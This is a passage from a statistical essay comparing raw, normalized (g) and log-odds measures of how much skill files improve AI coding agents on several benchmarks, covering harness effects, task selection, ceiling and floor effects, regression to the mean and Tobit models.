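| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% → 58.4% | 25.7 (1) | 0.381 (2) | 1.06 (1) |
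| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% → 60.8% | 24.8 (2) | 0.387 (1) | 1.01 (2) |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% → 53.0% | 23.3 (3) | 0.332 (4) | 0.98 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% → 50.1% | 23.2 (4) | 0.318 (7) | 1.00 (3) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% → 54.0% | 20.6 (5) | 0.310 (8) | 0.85 (7) |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% → 66.5% | 19.7 (6) | 0.370 (3) | 0.81 (8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% → 52.8% | 19.0 (7) | 0.287 (9) | 0.78 (9) |
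| Grok 4.3 | 22.8% → 41.7% | 18.8 (8) | 0.244 (10) | 0.88 (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% → 61.2% | 18.2 (9) | 0.319 (6) | 0.74 (11) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% → 44.7% | 17.2 (10) | 0.237 (11) | 0.76 (10) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% → 34.9% | 16.8 (11) | 0.205 (12=) | 0.89 (5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% → 67.3% | 15.8 (12) | 0.326 (5) | 0.66 (12) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% → 47.2% | 13.6 (13) | 0.205 (12=) | 0.57 (13) |
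| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% → 41.4% | 11.5 (14) | 0.164 (15) | 0.50 (14) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% → 53.1% | 11.1 (15) | 0.191 (14) | 0.44 (15) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% → 54.1% | 8.4 (16) | 0.155 (16) | 0.34 (16) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% → 48.2% | 7.1 (17) | 0.121 (17) | 0.29 (17) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% → 20.1% | 4.1 (18) | 0.049 (18) | 0.28 (18) |

GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, which had the highest baseline, ranks 12th by both raw gain and log-odds gain but 5th by g. MiniMax M2.7, which had the second-lowest baseline, ranks 11th by raw gain and joint 12th by g but 5th by log-odds gain. The choice of scale can therefore change whether strong or weak agents appear to benefit more from these skill files.

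Raw gain and log-odds gain rank the agents in a very similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Most of the agents' scores move within the middle of the scale, where the log-odds curve is nearly straight. The two corrections correlate less with each other (0.80) than either does with raw gain. The log-odds figures are only descriptive, because they come from averages over tasks of mixed difficulty.

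The bottom of the table barely changes across the three scales. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained less than almost every other agent on all three. Both started above 40% but still had more than 50 points of headroom, so a lack of headroom can't be the main reason for their small gains. Opus 4.8 opened the files in 84% of its assisted attempts, so a failure to open them can't be the main reason in its case either.

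### Why equal g hides unequal log-odds gains

MiniMax M2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tie at g = 0.205, but their log-odds gains are 0.89 and 0.57. The gap follows from the earlier identity, log-odds gain = ln(p1/p0) − ln(1 − g). Dividing p1 = p0 + g(1 − p0) by p0 gives p1/p0 = 1 + g/odds0, where odds0 is the baseline odds. The odds ratio, the factor by which the help multiplied the odds of passing, is therefore

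odds ratio = (1 + g/odds0)/(1 − g)

The log-odds gain is the logarithm of this ratio. Only the term g/odds0 depends on the agent's baseline, and it grows as the baseline falls. MiniMax M2.7 had baseline odds of 0.22, so its odds ratio is (1 + 0.93)/0.795, or about 2.4. Sonnet's baseline odds were 0.50, so its ratio is about 1.8.

The differences are larger when baselines are further from the middle of the scale. An agent that starts at 5% needs a gain of 1.82 logits to reach a g of 0.205, while one that starts at 90% needs only 0.25. The required gain levels off at −ln(1 − g), which is 0.23 here, as the baseline approaches 100%, and grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero. If two agents have the same g, the weaker one therefore always has the larger log-odds gain, simply because of how g is defined.

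We can't conclude from this pair that MiniMax made better use of its files. If the 261 attempts in each condition were independent, the difference of 0.31 logits would have a standard error of about 0.27. The true standard error is probably smaller, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, but it isn't negligible. Runtime errors also ended nearly 10% of Sonnet's attempts both with and without skill files, a far higher share than for any other agent, and those attempts counted as failures.

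The evaluation company Vals AI has since rerun the benchmark with newer models and a few of the old ones, and last updated its results on November 19, 2026. In the rerun, Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands gained 21.2 points, compared with 13.6 in the original, and finished at 49.05%. Its g becomes 0.29 and its log-odds gain becomes 0.91. This breaks the tie in g and makes the log-odds gain almost the same as MiniMax M2.7's in the original experiment. Most of the increase in Sonnet's gain came from its baseline, which was nearly six points lower. The gains for MiniMax M3 and Grok 4.3 rose by only two or three points.

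### Does either correction remove the effect of the baseline?

Across the 18 agents, baseline has a correlation of −0.03 with raw gain, +0.32 with g, and −0.20 with log-odds gain. Taken at face value, these figures count against g, because raw gain was almost unrelated to baseline and dividing it by headroom created a correlation, much as it did in the data that Nissen and colleagues used against g.

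But one weak agent is responsible for most of this. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had both the lowest baseline and the lowest gain. Without it, the correlations are:

| | All 18 agents | Without Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and raw gain | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Baseline and g | +0.32 | +0.10 |
| Baseline and log-odds gain | −0.20 | −0.48 |

The results now resemble those of Hake's survey. Raw gain falls as the baseline rises, g hardly changes, and log-odds overcorrect in favour of weak agents. Including only the 15 agents that used OpenHands makes little difference. The correlation between baseline and g is then 0.18 with Flash Lite and −0.11 without it.

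Flash Lite may not belong in the comparison. It opened the skill files in only 46% of its assisted attempts, less often than any other agent, so its small gain partly reflects files it didn't open. On the other hand, MiniMax M2.7 started only two points higher and gained four times as much, and excluding receivers because they gained little can make any score look comparable. Eighteen agents are too few to settle the question. Even with all of them included, the true correlation between baseline and g could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.7. Luck in the baseline scores also lowers the correlation between baseline and raw gain, though by no more than about 0.14.

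A comparable score should not only have a correlation near zero but also give similar values to all receivers. As a simple check, the standard deviation divided by the mean is 37% for raw gain, 38% for g and 36% for log-odds gain, so neither correction brings the agents noticeably closer together. Even on the cautious assumption that all attempts were independent, sampling error can explain less than half of the variance in raw gain, so most of the disagreement comes from something other than headroom or sampling error.

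### The same model in a different harness

Part of the difference in gains comes from the harness. Three models appear in the table twice, once in OpenHands and once in their developer's own harness. All three gained more in their developer's harness, with an average gain of 20.9 points compared with 15.3 in OpenHands.

The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.7, which began at 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. The same skill files raised it by 18.2 points in Claude Code (g = 0.319) but only 11.1 in OpenHands (g = 0.191). Because the starting levels were nearly identical, no headroom adjustment, or any other formula based only on starting level, could make the two scores agree. The receiver therefore has to be defined as the model and harness together.

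It is less clear why the harness matters so much. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the skill files in 90% of attempts in Gemini CLI but only 54% in OpenHands, which could explain its smaller gain there. But Opus 4.7 opened them slightly more often in OpenHands and still gained less there. Zhang and Long point to another possible cause. The benchmark's maintainers inspected a sample of OpenHands attempts and found 48 skills built into the harness listed in most of the assisted attempts, ahead of the task's own skills, and in four of the six unassisted ones. The agents may therefore have had some help even without the task's skills, and a longer list to search when they had them. Zhang and Long don't think three pairs are enough to attribute the smaller gains to the longer list, which seems right.

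In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, testing three models in each of three harnesses on 87 SkillsBench tasks, again with three attempts per condition. They explicitly told the assisted agents to consult the files. The last two columns are calculated from their pass rates.

| Model and harness | Baseline → assisted | Raw gain | g | Log-odds gain |
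|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 42.2% → 54.0% | 11.9 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 30.7% → 47.9% | 17.2 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 24.1% → 43.7% | 19.5 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Codex | 34.1% → 44.4% | 10.3 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 35.6% → 50.2% | 14.6 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenCode | 36.4% → 48.3% | 11.9 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
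| Qwen3.5-27B, Codex | 2.3% → 6.9% | 4.6 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenClaw | 3.4% → 17.2% | 13.8 | 0.14 | 1.76 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 13.4% → 24.5% | 11.1 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

For GPT-5.5, g works reasonably well because it varied much less than the other two scores while the model's baseline changed by 18 points across harnesses. DeepSeek's gains ranged from 10 to 15 points even though it started at nearly the same level in all three harnesses, which supports the same conclusion as the Opus 4.7 results.

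The choice of scale matters most for Qwen. In Codex, it had the smallest raw gain and the smallest g of all nine agents but the second-largest log-odds gain. That log-odds gain depends on a baseline of six passes in 261 attempts, so a few more or fewer passes would change it a lot. Cheng and colleagues observe that GPT gained more than Qwen in every harness, so the skill files widened the gap between them. Measured in log-odds, GPT gained more than Qwen only in OpenCode.

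The same model in the same harness can gain different amounts from skill files in different experiments. GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 19.7 points in the experiment by Li and colleagues and 11.9 in the one by Cheng and colleagues. Li and colleagues gave partial credit, while Cheng and colleagues counted only full passes. Partial credit added only about four points to this agent's average score, so there must be other differences in how the two groups ran their experiments.

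*SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a design that would help separate these influences. It runs a common pool of models in four harnesses, compares harnesses only when the model is the same, and reports both raw and normalized gains with confidence intervals. Li and colleagues give confidence intervals for pass rates but not for g.

### What the choice of tasks does to each score

SkillsBench's maintainers accepted 87 of the 400 tasks that contributors proposed, and their criteria mean that the benchmark isn't a random sample of what agents do. They wanted tasks that become significantly easier with skill files, and rejected those that agents could solve without guidance. They also ran several agents with and without the files to confirm that each task gave a meaningful signal, so a task on which agents did equally well either way was unlikely to be accepted.

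This selection makes the average gain a poor guide to ordinary skill files. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) pooled 607 pairs of tasks and skill files from SkillsBench and two other collections. The average gains were small for every model, with no clear difference between strong and weak ones. The paper then kept only the 103 pairs it classed as sensitive to skills.

Task selection also affects the three scores differently, and here g has an advantage. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks alone and 75 with help, and the maintainers then remove 20 easy tasks that it passed both times. It now passes 40 of 80 alone and 55 with help, so its raw gain rises from 15 points to 18.75 and its log-odds gain from 0.69 to 0.79. Its g stays at 0.375 because the removed tasks were never part of its headroom. Adding or removing easy tasks doesn't change g for an agent that always passes them.

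Impossible tasks lower g, especially for stronger agents. Adding 25 tasks that no agent can pass even with help would lower this agent's g from 0.375 to 0.23. A weaker agent that goes from 30 to 45 on the original 100 tasks would drop from 0.21 to 0.16, a proportionally smaller loss. SkillsBench contains tasks that the agents fail with or without skill files, so g probably understates how much of the achievable improvement the strong agents made.

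Such tasks also produce misleading zeros. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that discards a skill file for a given model when its gain is close to zero, on the theory that the model no longer needs it. On SkillsBench the rule discarded 31 files, but in 28 of those cases no attempt had fully passed the task, with or without the file. Neither g nor log-odds can distinguish these failures from cases where the model no longer needs the file.

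In a few tasks, the skill file gives information that an answer needs to pass the checker but that the instructions leave out. The earthquake task accepts only distances within 0.01 km of the reference answer, which depends on a particular map projection named only in the skill file. Zhang and Long ran the official checker on three answers for the same earthquake, each using a different way to measure distance, and only the one with the right projection passed. They found two similar tasks, one of them only by reading the code. The three tasks had an average gain of 74.6 points, and leaving them out lowers the overall average gain in Zhang and Long's data from 18.7 to 16.1 points.

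A strong agent can't guess an unstated rule much better than a weak one can. If all agents benefit equally from learning it, these three tasks add about 2.6 points to everyone's raw gain. That raises g by 0.05 for the strongest agent in the main table and by 0.03 for the weakest. For this kind of help, raw gain can be compared across agents, while g is biased towards strong ones. But the skill files also contain real guidance on these tasks, and nobody has yet rerun the agents with the missing rules added to the instructions.

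### Was the praise for g justified?

*SkillsBench Review*, an outside assessment of the benchmark's first version, recommends its method as standard practice for measuring help given to agents and says that g "enables comparison across different baselines". Most of the review's criticism concerns the tasks. The same people wrote the tasks and the skill files, so the files match the tasks unrealistically well. For instance, one file includes a script for comparing fund holdings between the same two quarters that its task covers. The review suggests that the average gain may therefore be an upper bound.

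The praise for running each task both ways holds up well, but the praise for g went beyond the evidence then available. The first version covered seven agents with baselines between 11.0% and 31.3%, so the largest headroom was only 1.3 times the smallest, and dividing by headroom could do little good or harm. The correlation with baseline was about −0.24 for raw gain and +0.22 for g, but seven agents are too few for either figure to mean much.

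The later results support a weaker claim. Excluding Flash Lite, g depends less on the baseline than the alternatives do, and it usefully ignores tasks that an agent already passes. But a skill file's g still depends heavily on which agent receives it, and for Opus 4.7 it also depends on the harness. The criticism about matching also applies to g more than the review suggests. If the files partly disclose what the checker tests for, agents of different strength may gain similar numbers of points for reasons unrelated to their headroom.

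*FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment management, recommends reporting gains separately for different baseline levels instead of as one overall number. This avoids choosing a formula, but it can mislead when each baseline comes from only a few attempts. Zhang and Long selected agent-task pairs with unassisted scores of at least 80%. The skill files appeared to lower scores by 16.1 points on the attempts used for the selection, but by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, on attempts they had set aside.

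## SkillAudit: when up to half the test scenarios are already at the ceiling

In SkillsBench, even the strongest agent failed about a third of its tasks with help, so every agent had plenty of headroom. The agents tested in SkillAudit were much closer to the ceiling, averaging between 63% and 80% without skill files and between 85% and 96% with them. One agent already had full marks on half the scenarios without the files. When that many scenarios are already at the ceiling, dividing by the headroom is no longer enough to correct the scores.

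### Tests built from the skill file

SkillsBench tests skill files on a fixed set of tasks, whereas SkillAudit builds its test scenarios from each file. SkillAudit covers 226 popular public skills from 23 occupational categories, such as law, teaching and farming. For each skill, a language model reads the file, works out its purpose and writes three scenarios that should call for the skill. The agent sees only the business goal, so the instructions don't reveal what the file contains.

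Each agent attempts every scenario once without the file and once with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judges both results against the same checklist, and each result's score is the share of checklist items it meets. The six agents combine four models with three harnesses. Dropping scenarios in which an attempt timed out or the judge failed left between 581 and 652 of the 678 scenarios for each agent.

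Each condition was run only once, so we don't know how much a score would change on a second run. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* lists this among its limitations. The judge may also add noise. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) warns that model judges can give different verdicts on the same code even when the prompt and marking scheme stay fixed.

### Fewer points but more of the headroom

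The table lists the agents from weakest to strongest baseline. The baselines and raw gains are SkillAudit's, and the other figures follow from them.

| Agent | Baseline → assisted | Raw gain | g | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Codex | 63.0% → 87.8% | 24.8 | 0.67 | 1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 64.7% → 85.4% | 20.7 | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 71.8% → 90.3% | 18.5 | 0.66 | 1.30 |
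| GPT-5.4, Codex | 76.3% → 94.6% | 18.3 | 0.77 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode | 79.4% → 92.4% | 13.0 | 0.63 | 1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 79.9% → 96.3% | 16.4 | 0.82 | 1.88 |

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* concludes that skills become less useful as agents get stronger. This holds for raw gain in points, which has a correlation of −0.90 with baseline. But baseline correlates positively with g (about +0.58) and with log-odds gain (+0.41), so the stronger agents, if anything, closed more of their remaining gap. The paper also observes that within each harness the stronger model gained fewer points, but in Codex and Claude Code that model had the higher g.

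But with only six agents, the true correlation between baseline and g could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.95, and leaving out a single agent can move the estimate as low as 0.37 or as high as 0.87. The agents also share models and harnesses, so they are not fully independent. The harness matters too, since Sonnet 4.6 started at almost the same level in Claude Code and OpenCode but had a g of 0.82 in one and 0.63 in the other. The results are enough to reject the general claim that stronger agents benefit less, but not to conclude that they benefit more.

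All six values of g are far above the SkillsBench average of 0.255. A likely reason is that SkillAudit derives its scenarios from the skill file, so the file covers most of what an agent gets wrong.

The choice of scale also affects which skills look best, because each skill has its own scenarios. For GPT-5.4 in Codex, education skills rank first among the 23 categories by raw gain (from 51.6% to 91.1%), while legal skills rank 12th (from 81.3% to 98.4%). By g, legal skills narrowly rank first at 0.91 and education skills rank eighth at 0.82. A category has only about 28 scenarios, so neither ranking is very reliable.

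### Scenarios with no room left

The share of scenarios with full marks at baseline ranged from 23.9% for Sonnet 4 to 50.3% for Sonnet 4.6, both in Claude Code. SkillAudit's scenarios were supposed to test what the agent can't do without the file, but for the stronger agents they often didn't.

When the baseline score on a scenario is already perfect, the gain can only be zero or negative, and neither normalized gain nor log-odds gain can be calculated. An evaluator could patch either formula, but no rescaling can recover the file's usefulness if the agent gets full marks both with and without it. The scores would be the same whether the file was worthless or would have helped enormously on a harder version of the task.

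A scenario at the ceiling can still reveal harm, and an item response model can still use it to estimate the agent's ability. It can also show whether a file makes the agent slower or increases its token use, even when the file can't improve the answer. By SkillAudit's measures, the files made GPT-5.4 in Codex about 13% slower on average and increased its use of input tokens by about 24%.

When an evaluator calculates g from average scores, as in the table above, scenarios where the agent already gets full marks carry no weight unless the file does harm, just like the easy tasks in SkillsBench. The formula therefore seems to handle the ceiling, but it measures each agent on a different test, made up of whatever that agent doesn't already get right.

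Over all scenarios, Sonnet 4 gained more than Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code (20.7 points against 16.4). The order reverses if we exclude the scenarios where each model already had full marks, assuming those scores stayed at 100%. Sonnet 4.6 then gained 33 points on the remaining half of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4 gained 27 points on the remaining three-quarters. However, these two gains are measured on different sets of scenarios.

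Dropping scenarios at the ceiling can make comparisons between agents misleading. Suppose a file adds 30 points on scenario A and 10 on scenario B for any agent with room to improve. A weak agent starts at 50% on both and gains 20 points on average (g = 0.40). A strong agent starts at 100% on A and 50% on B. With A dropped, the strong agent gains 10 points (g = 0.20). The file looks half as useful to the strong agent, even though both agents gained 10 points on B, the only scenario where they can be compared.

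An evaluator could keep only the scenarios on which every agent has headroom. All the agents would then take the same test, but it would be unusually hard and would leave out much of the evidence about the weaker agents.

Medical researchers face the same choice. *Right hemisphere atrophy rate associates with naming recovery* reports on 62 stroke patients, among whom those with larger strokes seemed to recover more of their ability to name objects (a correlation of 0.41). When the researchers excluded the 28 patients who had started near the top of the naming test, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, so they concluded that the relationship had disappeared. But excluding nearly half the patients to remove the ceiling also made the estimate less precise. With the remaining 34, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to +0.5, a range that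 includes the original 0.41.

### The built-in link between baseline and gain

The correlation of −0.90 is also less impressive than it looks. A gain is the assisted score minus the baseline, so the baseline is part of both quantities in the correlation. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling. Suppose that baseline and assisted scores are unrelated numbers with the same variance, V. The covariance between the baseline and the gain is then −V, and the variance of the gain is 2V, so the correlation is

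−V / √(V × 2V) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) use this result in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* to show why the obvious correlation is misleading. They mention trials in which blood pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with the highest initial pressure, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

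If the assisted scores vary less than the baselines, the built-in correlation is even stronger. It equals −s0/√(s0² + s1²), where s0 is the standard deviation of the baselines and s1 that of the assisted scores. In SkillAudit, these are 7.3 and 4.1 points across six agents, so the correlation is −0.87. Randomly assigning the six assisted scores to the agents would therefore produce, on average, almost the correlation that SkillAudit reports.

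Stroke researchers have argued about this for years, because many of them believe that most patients recover a fixed share of the function they have lost, often put at 70%. This means that g is constant. In *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) argued that the very high correlations behind this rule are probably inflated, because outcomes tend to vary less than baselines.

Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, defend the proportional recovery rule. They point out that any correlation can be rewritten to look coupled, and that patients' scores should bunch together as they recover, since people generally improve but don't regain more than they lost. In their view, coupling distorts the result only through measurement error in the baseline, which enters both sides of the correlation. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance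 of the proportional recovery rule* likewise recommends looking at how the spread of scores changes instead of relying on the correlation between baseline and change.

This defence is largely right for SkillAudit's averages. Each average covers about 600 scenarios, so there is little noise to create a false correlation, and the files did narrow the gap between the lowest and highest scores, from 17 points to 11. The correlation of −0.90 adds almost nothing to that observation, and it can't show whether the files helped the weaker agents more or the ceiling limited the stronger agents' gains.

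A ceiling can also distort g. Chong and colleagues describe a simulation by Hope's group in which every patient has the same underlying improvement of 33 points, but the scale stops at 66. The results look like proportional recovery. A patient who starts at 0 closes half the gap to the maximum, and anyone who starts at 33 or higher closes all of it. In such data, g rises with the baseline, as it does in SkillAudit, so the positive correlation there could come from a fairly constant benefit that the scale cuts off.

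### Why single runs flatter the low scorers

SkillAudit also divides the scenarios for GPT-5.4 in Codex into three groups by baseline score.

| Baseline score | Scenarios | Mean gain, as a share of the checklist | Scenarios with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 93 | 0.648 | 0% |
| 50% to 80% | 166 | 0.269 | 4.2% |
| Above 80% | 384 | 0.034 | 4.7% |

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* takes the top row to confirm that skills help most where the agent most needs help. The gains differ greatly in points, but a constant g of 0.77 would fit all three rows if the average baselines were about 16%, 65% and 96%. SkillAudit doesn't report those averages, but each of these values is possible.

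Regression to the mean also biases the results for both the low and high groups. Suppose an agent scores 40% on half its runs and 80% on the other half, purely by luck. If an evaluator sorts the scenarios by a single run, a file with no effect will seem to add 20 points in the low group and subtract 20 in the high group, even though the overall average correctly shows no change.

SkillAudit uses the same single run to sort the scenarios and to calculate their gains, so some regression to the mean must be happening. How much depends on the noise, which can't be measured from one run. If a fifth of the variance in baseline scores came from luck, a second run without any file would raise the low group by roughly 8 to 15 points and lower the high group by 2 to 4. The low group's 65-point gain would shrink but remain large, while the high group's 3-point gain could easily double. The change in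 the high group matters more, because anyone who concludes from the bottom row that skills are nearly useless to a competent agent is relying on a gain about as small as the possible bias.

The same luck inflates the ceiling rates, since an agent will have reached full marks on some scenarios only by chance.

### Repeated runs and comparison groups

Running the baseline again is the simplest remedy. Averaging several runs reduces the noise, and the differences between runs show how large it was. An evaluator can then correct the relationship between baseline and gain with a formula due to the statistician Nils Blomqvist:

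corrected slope = (observed slope + k) / (1 − k)

The slope is the change in gain for each extra point of baseline, and k is the share of the variance in baseline scores that comes from noise. If k is 0.2, an observed slope of −0.5 is corrected to −0.375, and an observed slope of −0.2 is corrected to zero. Chiolero and colleagues tested the method on simulated measurements of growing children. It recovered the true relationship even when half the variance was noise, as long as the estimate of k was accurate.

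A second remedy is to sort the scenarios with one baseline run and calculate the gains from a second baseline run, so that luck in the first can't affect the gains. When Zhang and Long did this, the apparent loss among SkillsBench's high scorers almost disappeared. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) similarly uses past runs to choose a small set of test items to stand in for a large one, and judges that choice only on later runs.

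Repeated assessments before treatment work better for models than for people. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests them for pain trials, partly because some patients begin the trial during a flare-up. But measurements taken close together may fall within the same flare-up, and then their errors are related. Two runs of a model that start from a clean state don't have that problem, so SkillAudit would only require more computing time to use this remedy.

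The third remedy is a comparison group that starts equally low. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, it is easy to mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent group that went without it. For skill files, an evaluator could rerun the low-scoring scenarios without the file, or with an irrelevant one. If scores rose by 65 points with the right file and by 10 without it, the evaluator would credit the file with 55.

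Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, combines such a comparison with a headroom adjustment. He trained a small language model on its own correct solutions to text-editing puzzles to test whether it improved most on a type of puzzle it had been bad at. He measured the share of headroom closed (g) and compared the weak type with an easy type and with another that had started about as low. He would credit the training with a special effect on the weak type only if it beat both. The design is sensible because it doesn't require g to be the right correction. If types that start low gain more for a reason the formula doesn't remove, the other type that started low should gain more too.

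### Estimating the scores above the ceiling

None of these remedies recovers what the test failed to measure. Tobit models, introduced by the economist James Tobin, are meant to estimate it. They assume that every observation has a true score, y*, which the test records only up to a maximum, b. A recorded score below b is treated as exact, while a score of b means only that y* is at least b. The model is then fitted by finding the normal distribution that best matches all the scores, and the average of that distribution can be well above the recorded average.

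So the full-mark results stay in the analysis. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* calls this censoring and distinguishes it from truncation, which discards the scores above a limit. Dropping SkillAudit's full-mark scenarios would be similar to truncation.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, extended the method to pairs of scores from before and after a treatment. In their simulations with 100 people, a medium-sized true gain and 10% of first scores at the maximum, the usual calculation, which ignores the ceiling, underestimated the gain by 15%. When the true scores were more spread out the second time, it underestimated the gain by 44%. With 30% of first scores at the maximum, the two underestimates rose to 39% and 72%. The Tobit estimates were close to the true gain throughout.

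They also reanalysed a memory test in which 96 young adults recalled a list of 12 words on two occasions. A third recalled all 12 the first time, and 42% did the second time. The average rose by 0.18 words, but the Tobit estimate of the true rise was 0.38.

For a word list, a score above the maximum makes sense, because the experimenter could have used a longer list of 20 words. Meeting 130% of a checklist is harder to interpret. If an agent has done everything the user wanted, its true score is the maximum and there is no hidden benefit to estimate. Wang and Li accordingly restrict the method to cases in which people hit the top of the scale before they reach their own limit. They also assume that the true scores follow a normal distribution. If half the scenarios had full marks, the estimated true scores for that half would depend on this assumption.

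Tobit models can also bias comparisons between agents that start from different scores. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* (Sayers, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2020) examined whether heavier patients benefit less from hip replacements, using a questionnaire scored from 0 to 48. Heavier patients start with lower scores, as weaker agents do. In a simulation where weight made no difference to the benefit, raw gains made heavier patients appear to benefit more, by 1.1 points per weight category, and an ordinary Tobit model made them appear to benefit less, by 0.7 points. Only a multilevel Tobit model correctly showed no difference, and it needed a third measurement to separate real differences from noise. When it was applied to 162,513 actual patients, with an assumed amount of noise in place of the third measurement, the multilevel model's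 estimates of the benefit hardly varied with weight.

An ordinary Tobit model would therefore be a poor way to compare skill gains across agents of different strength. The multilevel version might do better if evaluators repeated their runs, but Sayers and colleagues would rather use a test with no ceiling.

### Harder scenarios and the telecom study

*SKILLS* (Brett, 2026) has 37 scenarios in which an agent uses a phone company's systems for tasks such as looking up customers and handling faults. Nine harder scenarios, labelled "complex", depend on rules that appear only in the skill file, such as how heavily to weight different classes of customer when ranking faults.

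Over all 37 scenarios, the gain shrank as the baseline rose. The correlation was −0.79 across seven setups (six models, one of them at two reasoning levels). GLM-5 Turbo had the highest baseline and the smallest gain, from 73.0% to 78.4%. On the complex scenarios, for which Brett reports five of the setups, the picture was different:

| Setup | Overall gain | Overall g | Complex scenarios passed | g on complex scenarios |
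|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 Turbo | 5.4 points | 0.20 | 5 → 8 of 9 | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 13.5 points | 0.42 | 4 → 7 of 9 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron 120B, minimal reasoning | 10.8 points | 0.33 | 4 → 8 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Nemotron 120B, standard reasoning | 18.9 points | 0.47 | 4 → 7 of 9 | 0.60 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 18.9 points | 0.44 | 3 → 7 of 9 | 0.67 |

GLM-5 Turbo gained as much on these scenarios as two of the weaker setups. Dividing its overall gain by its headroom would not have shown this, because its overall g was also the lowest of the seven. Most of its other failures were on scenarios where the files didn't help, but those failures still count as headroom. Brett defined the complex group by what the scenarios require rather than by how the agents scored on them, which avoids the regression to the mean that affects SkillAudit's groups.

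The samples are very small, however. In a group of nine scenarios, each one changes the score by 11 points, and Brett ran each scenario only once per condition. He had also refined the skill files using results from the same scenarios. Baselines on the complex scenarios ranged only from three to five passes, so they hardly test whether strong and weak agents benefit equally. The data also contain small inconsistencies. GLM-5 Turbo's results by difficulty add up to 28 passes without the files and 31 with them, but its overall scores imply 27 and 29.

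Writing harder scenarios is still the most direct remedy for a test-side ceiling, as long as the difficulty comes from something the file addresses. Making a task longer or more confusing would lower the baseline without adding anything the file could help with. Harder scenarios can also make weak agents fail everything, particularly under strict pass-or-fail scoring like SkillForgeBench's, so a test for agents of very different strength needs scenarios across a wide range of difficulty.

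## SkillForgeBench: floor effects and receivers too weak to use the help

The agents in *SkillForgeBench* scored near the bottom of the scale, whereas those in SkillAudit were crowded near the top. Without help, they fully completed between 5% and 22% of tasks. The benchmark has 842 tasks, each built from a different skill file, and eight models attempt them in OpenHands with and without the file. A judge model checks the work against a list of requirements, usually eight. One task is to analyze the world's nickel supply, and its requirements include calculating each country's share and keeping the units consistent.

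Loose scoring gives an attempt the share of requirements it meets. Strict scoring gives it a pass only if it meets every one.

### Two scoring rules, two conclusions

The scores and raw gains below are SkillForgeBench's, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Model | Loose score | Loose gain | Strict score | Strict gain | Strict g | Strict log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8% → 85.7% | 5.9 | 21.7% → 40.9% | 19.2 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
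| GLM-5.2 | 76.9% → 84.1% | 7.2 | 20.0% → 36.8% | 16.8 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.3% → 81.5% | 6.2 | 15.0% → 28.5% | 13.5 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Hy3 | 73.9% → 80.9% | 7.0 | 14.0% → 27.3% | 13.3 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.2% → 78.1% | 5.9 | 11.2% → 20.1% | 8.9 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.8% → 79.2% | 7.4 | 8.9% → 18.4% | 9.5 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.6% → 71.7% | 5.1 | 5.3% → 13.3% | 8.0 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
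| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3% → 70.0% | 5.7 | 6.8% → 12.6% | 5.8 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

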